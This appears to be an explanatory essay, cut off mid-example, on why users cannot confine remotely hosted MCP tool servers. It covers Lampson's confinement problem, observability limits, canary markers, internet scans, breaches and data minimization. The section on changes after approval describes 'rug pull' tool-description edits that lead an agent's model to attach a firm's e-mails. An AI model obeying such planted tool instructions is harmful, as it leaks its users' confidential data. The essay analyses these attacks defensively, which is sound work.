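# Remotely hosted tool servers for AI agents and what can stand in for confining them

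## Confinement, and why a remotely hosted tool escapes it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools on a user's behalf. A tool is a function that the model can invoke, such as searching a mailbox or checking a document, and a tool server is a program that offers tools to agents. The common standard for finding and calling tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP call is a short message that contains the tool's name and the data it should work on. The server sends back a result, which the model reads before choosing its next step.

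A local tool server runs on the user's machine, where the agent's software starts it. A remote one runs on machines the user does not control, and the user connects to it by entering a web address and, usually, logging in. The operator is the company or person that runs a remote server, often on machines rented from another company, the cloud host. The platform is the company that supplies the agent, and it may also list or review the tools the agent can use.

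Safety advice differs for local and remote servers. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises agent developers to run local servers in a sandbox, with minimal privileges and restricted access to files and the network. For remote servers, the protocol's connection guide recommends connecting only to trusted sources, reviewing the permissions they request and taking care with sensitive data. A user could not sandbox a remote server, for reasons that go back to a three-page note from 1973.

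Suppose a law firm's agent is helping with an unannounced merger. When a lawyer asks it to check the draft merger agreement, the agent sends the full text to a hosted contract-checking tool, which returns a list of undefined terms and contradictory clauses. The tool's operator, a small software company, runs it on machines rented from a large cloud host. The draft names the buyer, the target and the price, and anyone who learned just the target's name could trade on it. The firm wants the list of errors without anyone else learning anything from the draft.

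### Lampson's problem and his rules

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer with confidential data who calls a service, which is a program that someone else owns. In the example, the firm is the customer, the contract checker is the service and the operator is the owner. Lampson considered the problem of stopping a service from reading more than the customer hands over to be largely solved. He was concerned with the data that the customer must hand over for the service to do its work. Confinement means running the service so that it can pass this data only to its caller. Lampson wanted a method that would prevent any program, even a hostile one, from leaking the data, though the program might stop working under confinement.

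He had in mind a shared computer that ran many people's programs side by side under a supervisor, which handed out memory, files and processor time as the operating system does today. To follow his list of leaks, we can suppose for now that the firm runs the contract checker on its own computer and that the operator only has an account there.

| Leak in Lampson's list | The same leak from the contract checker |
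| --- | --- |
| The service has memory and keeps the data until its owner calls | The checker stores the draft and returns it when the operator next runs it |
| It writes to a permanent file in the owner's directory | The draft lands in a folder that the operator can open at leisure |
| It makes a temporary file and grants the owner access | The operator copies the draft before the check ends and the file disappears |
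| It sends a message to a process that the owner controls | The checker passes the text straight to the operator's program |
| It encodes data in the bill | A fee of $40.17 instead of $40.16 stands for one target company rather than another |
| It opens and closes files that the owner can also try to open | Each refusal or success gives the operator one bit of the draft |
| It varies its load on the system | The operator's program times its own work and reads bits from the slowdowns |

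The trick with opened files works on any system that stops one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The service needs only permission to read. It holds a file open or leaves it closed, and the owner's program receives one bit by trying to open the same file for writing. Lampson's version uses three files. One holds the bit, and the sender and receiver use the other two as clocks to mark when a bit is ready and when it has been taken. The load trick is noisier and may be very slow, but a suitable code will get the message through as long as the effect on the system is not zero. Lampson called paths like the load trick covert channels because they are "not intended for information transfer at all". He distinguished them from storage that the supervisor maintains and from legitimate channels such as the bill.

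Lampson's rules for closing these paths begin with memorylessness: a confined program must preserve nothing from one call to the next. If the program is also totally isolated, meaning that it calls no other program, confinement is certain. But total isolation is impractical, because even reading a file or taking a turn on the processor involves a call to the supervisor. Lampson therefore relaxed it to a rule he named transitivity, under which a confined program may call another program if the customer trusts that program or if it is also confined. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it not to leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

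Under the masking rule, the caller determines everything that the program feeds into the remaining channels, which are the bill and the covert channels. Lampson conceded that letting a customer write the bill sounds absurd, but pointed out that purchase orders work this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the sum, and the vendor can refuse the job. For covert channels, Lampson added that the supervisor must make the program's visible behavior match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic.

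Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding approach of limiting the number of bits a covert channel can carry. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, objects that this does not limit the harm when the sender can choose which bits to send. In the merger example, if an outsider already suspects one company of being the target, a single bit meaning "yes" is worth nearly as much as the whole draft, and a one-cent difference in a bill can carry that bit.

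### The goal as a formula

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave this kind of goal an exact form in 1982 under the name of non-interference. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets it out for a machine that starts in a state s₀ and receives a sequence α of actions. Each action comes from some domain, which here can simply mean a party such as the firm or the operator. A policy fixes which parties may influence which others. For a party v, purge(α, v) is the sequence α after deleting every action by a party that may not influence v. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every further action a,

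output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

where run(s₀, α) is the state that the machine reaches after α, and dom(a) is the party that performs a. Let the operator be that party, and let the policy forbid the firm to influence it. The equation then requires that whatever the operator does to the machine, the machine's response is the same as if the firm had never called.

This is stricter than what Lampson asked for, since it hides even the fact that a call took place and does not allow for a bill. Rushby mainly discusses a looser kind of policy, which permits influence only through a named intermediary. His standard example is an encryption device in which message text may cross from the secret side to the public side only through the cipher, while the addresses go through a separate bypass. An invoice that the firm fills in itself would fit that pattern, because the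 operator would learn only what the invoice contains.

### Why the user cannot confine a remote tool

The case against confining a remote tool from the user's side rests on three premises.

1. Only whoever runs a program can impose confinement on it.
2. Every rule of confinement depends on a supervisor that the customer trusts.
3. A remote tool runs under a supervisor that belongs to the operator or to its cloud host.

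If all three hold, the user can confine nothing but the input. The firm decides what the agent sends, and its control stops there.

The premise about who runs the program comes almost directly from Lampson, who wrote that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" on its execution. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, likewise define confinement for a "borrowed program", meaning someone else's program that the borrower allows to access data. Local tool servers fit this well. The security policy of the Model Context Protocol notes that an agent's software has full process control over a server it launched. If the operator sold the contract checker as a download, the firm could run it with no network connection and wipe the machine afterwards. The same code on the operator's server runs under none of those restrictions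 and cannot impose them on itself.

A careful operator might confine its own tool, but the operator would choose the restrictions and could lift them at any time. The firm would not notice when the restrictions were imposed or when they were lifted.

Recent work on confining agents has the same boundary. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that encloses an agent's model, tools and memory and monitors every file, network and control channel leading out. Its guarantees assume that the host machine and monitor are trustworthy and that the company supplying the language model, if the model runs elsewhere, does not collude with the attacker. A law firm could run its agent this way and have the monitor block the call that carries the draft, but the monitor cannot control the text once it lets the call through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves non-interference for a small programming language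 for writing agents. The proof treats all data sources as part of the program, and the paper lists this treatment of outside data and tools as a limitation. So a user can get strong guarantees about the agent's side of the exchange, but not about the remote server.

The premise about the supervisor looks weakest for memorylessness, because a reader can check this property from the code. Lampson observed that a procedure in the programming language ALGOL is memoryless if it has no persistent variables of its own and refers to no global ones. To check the contract checker, though, the firm would need its source code and someone to assure it that the server runs only this code and that the underlying system keeps no copy of what passes through, and whoever gave that assurance would again be acting as the supervisor.

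MCP has been stateless since July 2026, so each request carries its own context and any copy of the server can answer it. An operator could still keep every draft it received without violating the standard. When the Model Context Protocol project announced the change, it said that the change "doesn't force your application to be stateless". Servers that need to keep state issue an identifier and receive it back with later calls, and the security guide recommends storing that state under the user's identity.

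Enforcing isolation and transitivity requires intercepting the tool's calls to other programs. The contract checker may well pass the draft to a language model at another company. Under Lampson's rule, that model must be either trusted by the firm or confined, but the firm may not know it exists. Masking is slightly easier, since the firm can insist on a flat monthly fee so that the bill reveals nothing. But the firm cannot mask the server's disk traffic or outgoing connections without controlling the machine.

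The operator holds the administrator's password for the supervisor, and the cloud host controls the layer beneath. The firm might reasonably trust a large cloud host more than a small software company, but that trust does not help much, because the cloud host's customer is the operator. In an ordinary rental, the cloud host keeps other tenants out of the operator's machines but does not restrict the operator's own access.

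An administrator can, roughly speaking, read the machine's entire memory. If the operator has that power, Rushby's equation can hold only if the firm's calls leave no trace in memory. But a contract check takes many machine steps, and the draft has to stay in memory while they run, so an administrator who looks during the check can read it.

Most of Lampson's list is irrelevant to a remotely hosted tool. In his note, the service's owner could not see the data directly, so the program had to leak it to him. A remote operator receives the draft as ordinary text on its own machine, so no program has to signal through file locks or one-cent differences. Network encryption protects the text only as far as the operator's server, where the text must be decrypted for the tool to work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires user consent before an agent exposes data to a server, but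 it states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

In *Perspectives on Security*, Lampson (2015) summed up how security worked in the first years of computing, when one person had the whole machine: "You bring your data, control the machine, take everything away". The law firm brings its data, but it does not control the machine or take everything away.

There are two ways to resist the conclusion. The first is to run the tool locally, which restores confinement completely. A firm keeping a merger secret should probably accept this option if the operator offers it. Many operators will not offer it, since the program may be their main asset. Lampson also noted that a service may be proprietary and may need protection from its customer. Other tools cannot move because their value lies in a large database or in an account on somebody else's system. The second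 way is to dispute who owns the supervisor, since a chip inside the operator's machine might fill that role against the operator's wishes.

Without those, the user can control only the input. Lampson's cautious customer grants access only to what the service needs, and the firm can do the same by striking out the names, sending one clause instead of the whole agreement, or sending nothing. The platform can likewise drop a tool from its list or ask the lawyer to approve each call, but either measure works only before the text is sent.

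### What a leak leaves behind

Lampson noted that a service can also injure its customer by not performing as advertised. The customer can then use the wrong outputs as evidence in a claim for restitution. But when a service leaks the customer's data, Lampson wrote, "there will generally be no indication" that it has done so.

In the example, if the contract checker misses two termination clauses that contradict each other, the firm can find the error by comparing the draft with the tool's list. If the operator copies the draft and sells it, the list stays the same. The firm could send test documents for a year without learning whether the operator copies them, because an honest operator and a copying one can return identical answers every time. A customer can therefore learn from experience which tools are accurate, but very little about which ones keep documents confidential.

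Confinement would have eased this problem as well as prevented the leak. Lampson remarked that a confined program that misbehaves may well get caught trying to escape, because the supervisor stands in its way. A program on a remote server has nothing to escape from, so it makes no escape attempt that could be detected.

Leaks do sometimes come to light later, as the word "generally" in Lampson's sentence allows. The target's share price may jump a week before the announcement, or a rival bidder may turn out to know the price. But by then two boards, their banks and another law firm have also had the draft, so evidence of a leak isn't enough to show that the operator was responsible.

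Since the user cannot confine a remotely hosted tool, the practical choice is among substitutes: sending less data or only encrypted data; remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a report of the code it has loaded; confidential computing, which aims to keep data unreadable to whoever runs the machine; contractual terms; and audits. These may offer prevention, meaning the leak cannot happen; detection, meaning somebody would notice it; or redress, meaning somebody would be held liable for it. *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2016) describes everyday security as a matter of "value, locks, and punishment", with locks that keep most burglars out and courts that punish enough of the rest. Much of commercial life relies on that mixture, and redress works well where losses are small and culprits are easy to find. It works poorly for a leaked merger, because the loss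 may exceed anything a small operator could pay and no court can make the target's name secret again. Redress also depends on detection, and remote leaks tend to be hard for the customer to detect.

Four questions make the substitutes comparable:

1. Which property does it guarantee? "The operator cannot read the draft" and "the operator has promised to delete the draft" are different properties, and a vendor may call both of them privacy.
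2. Against whom does it hold? A measure that stops a curious employee of the cloud host may do nothing about the operator, and one that binds the operator may not reach a company to which the operator forwards the text.
3. On which assumptions does it rest? Somebody has to be trustworthy in every scheme, whether a chip maker, an accountant or the operator itself, and the firm should be able to name them.
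4. Would a breach show? If the guarantee failed on the day the agent sent the draft, the firm would need some sign of it, from a source that the operator does not control, while there was still time to act.

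## What a user can observe of a remote tool server

The law firm can see what its agent sends to the contract checker and what comes back. It can also see the list of tools the server offers, since the agent needs the list to choose a tool. The firm cannot see what the operator does with the draft before replying or in the months afterwards.

| What the firm might want to know | What its side of the connection shows |
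| --- | --- |
| What the tool is for | The names, descriptions and input formats in the server's tool list |
| What the agent handed over | The full request |
| What the tool returned | The full reply, and how long it took |
| Where the server runs | A network address, which may belong to a relay in front of the server |
| Which code is running now | At most a version label, which the operator writes |
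| Whether the operator stores the draft or logs it | Nothing |
| Which employees can open it | Nothing |
| Which other companies receive it | Nothing |

A chat reply doesn't show whose machines produced it, so onward transfers can surprise even the customers of well-known companies. In November 2026 Notion, which sells software for notes and documents, warned customers about a break-in at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reported that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most of the transcripts were unattributable. Many customers probably still can't find out whether theirs were among them.

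### When the platform makes the call

The firm may not even see the traffic. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, Claude connects to remote servers from Anthropic's cloud, not from the user's device, whether the user is on the website, the desktop program or the phone app. If the firm monitored its own network, it would record connections to Anthropic but none to the contract checker. Only Anthropic could see the server's network address and exact response time. Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, is an exception, since Anthropic's *What is MCP?* lists it among the clients that communicate locally.

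Anthropic does not forward users' network addresses or user IDs to tool servers, so an operator that requires no login learns little about who is calling. This offers little protection in the merger example, because the draft names the parties.

OpenAI has a similar setup for developers who build agents on its models. Its programming interface contacts the remote server and gives the developer a record of each call, with the input the model generated and the output the server returned. By default it requests approval before sending any data to a remote server, though developers can switch this off to save time. It keeps the records for 30 days if the developer has turned storage on and the organization has no zero-retention agreement. The developer decides whether the lawyer sees these records.

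Such records are good evidence of what the user sent, because the server's operator did not write them, but they don't show what happens on the operator's machines. OpenAI warns that data sent to a remote server falls under that server's own rules on retention and location, so a European customer's guarantee that its data stays in Europe does not cover data sent in the call. It also advises developers to choose servers hosted by the service itself over "aggregators" that pass requests along, and to check carefully how any aggregator uses the data.

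### Two servers that no test can tell apart

Suppose the firm wants to test whether the contract checker copies its drafts, and there are two possible versions of the checker. One deletes each draft after checking it. The other returns the same replies after the same delays, but also sends every draft to the checker's owner. A test is any procedure that sends documents, records the replies and their timing, and ends in a verdict. It can run for years, and the tester can choose each document based on all the earlier replies.

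The first document goes out before there is any reply to learn from, so the tester chooses it in the same way whichever version is at the other end. Both versions answer it identically. The tester then has the same record in hand when choosing the second document, and again when choosing the third, for as many rounds as the test lasts. (If the tester or the server makes random choices, the two records have the same probability distribution instead of being word for word the same.) The verdict depends on nothing but the record, so

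P(verdict "copies" | copying version) = P(verdict "copies" | honest version)

A test that flags nine in ten copying servers would therefore also flag nine in ten honest ones. The replies also give the firm no reason to change its estimate, because each possible record is as likely to come from a copying server as from an honest one. If the firm initially saw a 10% chance that the operator was copying, it should still see the same chance afterwards.

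The assumption about timing is reasonable, even though copying a file takes time. The operator can send the reply first and make the copy afterwards. If the server already logs each request for debugging, copying may need no extra step. The firm also has no honest version of the server to time for comparison, and normal network variation would mask a few extra milliseconds.

A better objection is that operators make mistakes. The argument covers only a server whose copying leaves no trace in its replies, and real servers sometimes leak other people's data. SentinelOne describes a 2026 flaw in MCP server software, CVE-2026-25536, that could send one client's replies to another when many clients were connected at once. If the firm received a clause from a stranger's contract, it would know that something was wrong. But it would be lucky to find out that way, and a competent operator that copied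 documents on purpose would not leave such evidence in its replies.

The firm also cannot check whether Rushby's equation for non-interference holds, because the equation concerns what the operator gets from the machine, and the firm sees only the replies it receives.

### What planted data can catch

The firm can look for evidence outside the replies. It could draft an agreement for a merger between two invented companies and include an e-mail address that appears nowhere else. If a message arrives at that address, somebody has used the draft. A web address works the same way, since the firm can record every visit to a page that nobody else should know about.

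Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, used a similar method to test tool servers for security flaws. If a tool accepted a web address as input, the testing software could give it an address the researcher controlled and watch for a connection. This shows whether a server will fetch any address a stranger gives it, which is dangerous if the server can also reach private systems. The same method can detect whether an operator, or one of its suppliers, automatically opens every link in the documents it receives.

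A marker gives a signal only when someone uses the marker itself. It does not reveal whether the operator stores the draft, an employee reads it, or someone trades on the information. The operator can also copy selectively, taking only documents from law firms' accounts or only those that name companies it can find on a stock exchange. A draft about a merger of invented companies would not pass that second filter, so the firm would learn only how the operator treats documents it has no interest in copying.

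A clean result can prove very little, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that the operator copies everything, and that whoever holds the copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of touching any given marker while the firm is watching. With 100 markers, the chance that the firm detects nothing is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A firm that initially put the probability of such copying at 10% should still put it at about 9%. If the chance per marker is instead 1 in 20, as it might be for an operator that sells e-mail addresses to advertisers, the chance of detecting nothing falls to about 0.6%, and the firm's estimate should fall to less than 0.1%. Markers are therefore worth planting to detect crude, bulk misuse, but they are close to useless against one curious employee who reads a merger agreement and calls a broker.

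A hit is much more informative than silence, but it does not identify who leaked the text, because the platform and any company the operator passed it to also saw it. The firm can narrow down the source by using a separate marker for each tool and platform, but it still cannot distinguish an operator that sold the draft from one that lost it in a break-in.

### What scans of the public internet have found

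Researchers who scan the internet can compare thousands of servers, which no customer can do. The largest count comes from Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*. In November 2026 they collected traces of tool servers from 41 directories, software registries, public logs of web certificates, configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub and the documentation of advertising networks. They counted 332,130 servers that run only remotely, 151,497 that exist only as packages to install locally, and 21,129 available in both forms. (The paper also gives 332,130 as the number of addresses for all remote servers together, so one of those two figures is probably slightly off.)

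Remote servers outnumber local ones by about two to one on this count, but one operator may have several addresses. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 1,118 servers by hand for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* and discarded 387 as duplicates. Totals also depend heavily on the counting method. Padilla cites a scan by the company Censys that found about 21,000 servers in May 2026.

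Most scans of remote tool servers get no further than the login. Pouryousef and colleagues contacted all 332,130 addresses on November 12, 2026. Of these, 101,363 listed their tools without credentials, 159,724 required them, and about 71,000 did not complete the exchange for other reasons. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, calls this a tradeoff between security and observability, because a login that blocks attackers also blocks anyone checking the tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Of the 76 servers that Sohail could reach, 63 required a login. A scanner could read the tool lists of only seven, and it found no problems in them.

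| Study | Date of the data | Servers or addresses | Behind a login or key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | November 2026 | 332,130 contacted | 48% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 live | 59% |
| Sohail | June 2025 | 179 tried, 76 reachable | 83% of those reachable |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 confirmed, 414 tested | Left out of the tests |

The figures in the last column differ mostly because the researchers sampled different servers. Sohail took 150 of the 179 addresses from one commercial registry, Smithery, which requires a login for the servers it hosts. Padilla tested only servers that were open to strangers, which largely explains why 91.8% of them lacked OAuth, the standard login method for remote tools. A contract checker with paying customers would presumably require a login, so it would belong to a group that these scans barely cover.

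Sohail also found that 65 of the 76 reachable servers had network addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for others. The sum of the squared shares, a standard index of market concentration on which a monopoly scores 1, was 0.736, and antitrust authorities call anything above 0.25 highly concentrated. The sample is too small to support that figure for the whole market, and too reliant on Smithery, since 56 of the 76 servers shared a single Smithery domain. For most of these servers, though, the address may identify only a relay and not the computer that reads the draft, because Cloudflare often passes traffic to machines elsewhere. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) presents a survey of 15,465 listed servers by the security company OX. The survey found some servers behind consumer tunnels, services that connect a private computer to the internet,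 and no vetting by the marketplaces that list them.

Scans are good at finding flaws that outsiders could exploit. Padilla's tests of 414 servers found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, and the full set of 640 confirmed servers listed 687 tools for running system commands without credentials. Zhou and colleagues closely examined 119 servers with OAuth logins and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Most of the servers they sampled that had no login were demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. One, however, was an internal customer database that its owner had left open by mistake, and any visitor could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Zhou and colleagues assume that the server itself is not compromised and look for attacks by third parties, so their study does not cover what an operator does with its own customers' data.

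The advertising study comes closest to measuring how operators treat what they receive. Pouryousef and colleagues sent invented queries to 355,460 tools that appeared to only read data, then searched the replies and the tool descriptions for paid content. They found evidence of ads at 579 of the 101,363 open addresses, or 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads had an explicit label, and about two thirds of the links concealed where they led.

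The researchers also tested whether the query affected the choice of ads for 171 tools that returned them. They sent each tool four queries in five rounds, 15 minutes apart, and measured the overlap between two sets of ads as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.938. Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42 on average, although it made no difference for 45% of the tools. Some operators therefore use the content of a request to choose which ads to return. The researchers could see this because the ads came back in the replies. The test would have missed an operator that sold the queries and returned no ads, and the study leaves to future work whether servers forward data to third parties.

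The researchers found a similar limit in local packages. Of 52 packages that served ads, 22 fetched paid links from the operator's machine, which the researchers could not inspect. A tool the firm downloads may still send data out unless the firm also cuts the tool's network connection.

Padilla's repeated scans show how hard it is to watch a server over time. On July 21, 2026 the scan confirmed 464 servers. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers. Padilla's inference that developers deploy servers quickly and without security review goes further than the data. The paper also lists test deployments, restarts and developers' laptops going offline as likely causes, and some of those servers may have been back the next day. The scans do show that an address is a poor way to identify a server. If a server disappears after a complaint, the same code can reappear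 at another address with nothing to connect the two.

In all of these studies, researchers had only the remote access that a customer has. A scanner can only send requests and read the replies, so the argument about the two contract checkers applies to it as well as to the firm. Scanning more servers would not make it possible to estimate how many operators keep copies.

### Changes after approval

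A user approves a server based on its tool list, but the operator can change the list afterwards. Suppose the contract checker's description originally lists only the text of an agreement as input. A month later the operator adds "related correspondence, to improve accuracy". The agent's model treats the new description as an ordinary instruction for using the tool and may start attaching the firm's e-mails. Security researchers call a hostile change like this a rug pull. Anthropic and OpenAI warn users that developers may update the behavior of their tools unexpectedly.

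Changes in wording are detectable in principle. Padilla's software requested a server's tool list, waited 30 seconds or called a tool, and requested the list again. It flagged any unannounced difference in the tools' names or input formats. The study reports some form of tool poisoning, a category that includes these changes, on 47 of the 414 servers tested. A 30-second wait would miss a change made a month later. The agent's software can detect later changes by saving the list that the user approved and comparing every later version with it. Sohail suggests requiring operators to enter each version of their tool descriptions in a public log, so that outsiders could check for changes even when the server requires a login.

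Neither method would detect a change to the code if the operator left the description alone. The contract checker could begin sending drafts to a cheaper language model at another company without any change to its tool list. The firm's login would still work, since it controls who may call the tool, not which code answers. The operator can also change. The OX survey found servers on expired domains, and anyone who registers an expired domain can receive whatever agents still send to it.

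The protocol release of July 28, 2026 affects how soon an agent receives a new tool description. The server now sets a time limit within which the agent's software may reuse a tool list without requesting it again. The server notifies only clients that have signed up for notice of changes, as the Model Context Protocol project explains. OpenAI's interface doesn't request the list again as long as a copy remains in the conversation. Keeping an old list shields a running conversation from newly planted instructions, but the user continues to see the approved description even though the code behind it may have changed.

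The same release changed who can observe a whole interaction. Before it, an agent and a server opened a session with a handshake, and each later request carried the session's identifier. Operators running several copies of a server typically had to send all of a session's requests to the same copy or keep a shared store of sessions. The stateless protocol has no such sessions. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, points out that an interaction could previously be observed in full from at least one point, and argues that no single component can now observe all of it. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, concludes that a company's security filter must inspect every call instead of only the start of a session.

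Siddique's claim seems right for the machines between the agent and the server but too strong for the two ends. The agent's software, or the platform that runs it, still sends every request and receives every reply, so it can keep a full record. The server's operator can also reconstruct the interaction from its own logs, especially if the customer logs in. The release also makes filtering a little easier, because a filter can now read the tool's name in a header without opening the message. A firm could use the header to block the contract checker entirely, but to stop a particular draft, the filter would still have to read the text.

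The release also standardized a format for tracing a request through several systems. In principle, such a trace could follow the draft from the agent to the contract checker and on to the checker's language model. But Siddique notes that such a record is only as trustworthy as the party that kept it. Each company writes its own part of the trace, so an operator could hide a transfer by leaving it out.

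### How failures at hosted servers came to light

Asana, which makes project-management software, released a remote MCP server on May 1, 2025. A bug, apparently present from the start, could show users information from other companies' accounts. Asana found the bug on June 4 and took the server offline the same day. It notified customers on June 16, according to UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes the notice. Nudge Security reports that Asana said about 1,000 customers were affected.

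In the meantime, customers had little information. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), which reproduces Asana's status notices, shows that the company described the server as "undergoing maintenance" on June 5 and first mentioned a bug on June 16. Asana then asked customers to check the data they had retrieved and delete anything that belonged to someone else. A company whose project plans were exposed could not have discovered this from the replies it received, because the plans would have appeared in another customer's replies. UpGuard reports no sign that anyone viewed the exposed data.

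A more serious case came in the autumn of 2026 at Mittwald, a German web host whose MCP server lets customers manage their websites through AI assistants. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the attacker found a flaw in the server and read the session tokens of customers who were using it. A session token replaces the password once a customer has logged in, so anyone who holds it can act as that customer. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reported that the intruder went undetected for eight days and compromised 56 customer projects. The company based its account on its own logs, which show some steps of the attack only seconds apart, but its customers had no such logs to consult.

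Outsiders are sometimes the first to notice a problem with a server. On Friday, March 20, 2026, UpGuard's researchers found an MCP server that exposed a private equity firm's sensitive data to anyone who connected, and notified the firm. The data was still accessible on Monday, so they wrote to two employees at their personal email addresses, and the data went offline later that day. According to UpGuard's *Shared Context*, the firm never replied or publicly disclosed the incident.

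These were accidents and a break-in, and in the first two cases the operator had reason to investigate and then warn its customers. An operator that deliberately copied documents would have no reason to do either.

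## Sending less data, or only encrypted data

The law firm cannot see whether the contract checker's operator copies its drafts, but it can control what its agent sends. It can leave out whatever the tool doesn't need, which is called data minimization. It can also pseudonymize the text by replacing names and figures with placeholders such as [COMPANY_1], then restoring the originals in the reply. Or it can encrypt the data in a way that lets the operator compute on it without reading it.

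### What the contract checker needs

Minimization works well for tools that answer narrow questions. A currency converter needs only an amount and two currencies, not the contract they came from. The contract checker, however, needs every definition in the agreement to identify an undefined term, and it needs both termination clauses to detect that they contradict each other. If the agent sent one clause at a time, the checker would flag terms that the agreement defines elsewhere and miss contradictions between clauses.

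The firm can still leave out the signature pages and the lists of the target's factories and customers. It could also look for undefined terms with a simple program on its own computer and send out only the clauses on payment and termination. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) automated a similar choice by having a small language model on the user's machine answer any request it classified as simple. This kept 94% of requests on the machine for a set of invented documents full of personal details, but only 38% for a set about program code. The study did not measure how good the local answers were.

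The text that does go out can carry placeholders.

| Detail in the draft | What the operator receives | Effect on the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target's name | [COMPANY_2], wherever the name occurs | None |
| The price | [AMOUNT_1] | The tool can't tell whether the installments add up to the price |
| The closing date | [DATE_1] | The tool can't tell whether closing comes before the termination date |
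| "a maker of insulin pumps with a plant in Ireland" | The same description, perhaps without the country | None |

The firm could multiply every amount by the same secret number and move every date by the same number of days. Sums would still add up and deadlines would stay in order. But ratios would also stay the same, so the operator could still see that the break-up fee is 3% of the price.

Software on the firm's side replaces the placeholders in the reply with the original text. In *PromptGraph* (2026), it restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in a private table on the user's machine. If the remote model rewrites [COMPANY_2] as "the second company", the phrase has no match, and the lawyer has to work out which company it means.

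Placeholders also protect only the names that the software finds. Agyemang and colleagues tested a standard detection tool on 500 invented documents, and it missed 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organizations' names. The law firm can do better because it knows who the parties are. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a "known entity" rule, which makes the software search for a name taken from the user's own records. The firm's list would need to include subsidiaries, directors and the deal's code name.

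### How a reader could still identify the parties

The remaining details can quickly identify the target. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that it could be any of 4,000 listed companies. If the draft shows that the target makes medical devices, 200 remain. A price between $2 billion and $3 billion might leave 15, and the plant in Ireland might leave two. The date of the draft could then point to the one that has just postponed its annual meeting. The operator also knows which law firm's account sent the draft, and the firm's regular clients may be public knowledge.

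Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, ran a similar test on real companies. They removed names, stock symbols, people, dates and price movements from 400 sets of company news and asked AI models to pick the company from four candidates. Commercial models were right in 62% to 74% of cases, while a guess based only on how much news each company usually gets would have been right in 28%. One model with openly available weights was right in only 32%. All four candidates came from the same industry and size group, so the models could not have used either to identify the company. Someone reading the merger draft would not have a list of four candidates, which makes the task harder, but would have a long contract to work from instead of a few news items.

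Web search also helps agents identify people whose names have been removed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) asked AI agents to identify the speakers in synthetic interviews, each based on a real person with public web pages. Reviewers had already removed people's names. They then tested defenses on 143 interviews, each of which at least one agent had already solved. A standard tool that masked the other names it could find changed 0.42% of the characters and lowered the average success rate only from 75.1% to 62.0%. At least one agent still found the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. Most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years.

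These rates would be lower for people who are hard to find online, but a listed company is probably easier to find than most people.

Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average success rate to 34.2%, though some models still treated the contradictions as transcription errors. This defense suits a contract checker unusually well, because finding an undefined term doesn't depend on what the target makes. The main difficulty is keeping the false details consistent over a hundred pages.

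Data is easier to disguise when it contains only numbers and no prose. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) replaced stock names and dates with aliases and sent trading models only figures such as returns and volatility. Ten attackers trying to reverse this recovered both the stock and the date in at most 1.5% of cases.

Pseudonymization can also make the answers worse. When Agyemang and colleagues had a small model answer 50 requests with and without placeholders, a judge model preferred the answers to the original text 78% of the time. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a language model predicted credit downgrades less accurately from companies' calls with investors when the calls were masked. In their example, 10,000 layoffs may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company, but the two announcements look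 the same after masking. The contract checker should be less affected, since it mainly compares clauses with each other.

Minimization prevents leaks of whatever the firm leaves out, because neither the operator nor anyone it passes the text to can leak a page they never received. Pseudonymization does not guarantee this protection, because a reader may be able to work out the names from what they already know or can look up. The firm would also get no sign that this had happened.

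### Computing on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, the firm encrypts its data and keeps the key. The operator computes on the encrypted data, or ciphertext, and sends back an encrypted result that only the firm can decrypt.

The Paillier scheme can add encrypted numbers. Suppose the buyer will pay $13 million in cash and $8 million in shares, and a remote tool has to add the two amounts.

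1. **Choose a key.** The firm picks two secret primes, 5 and 7, and publishes their product, 35.
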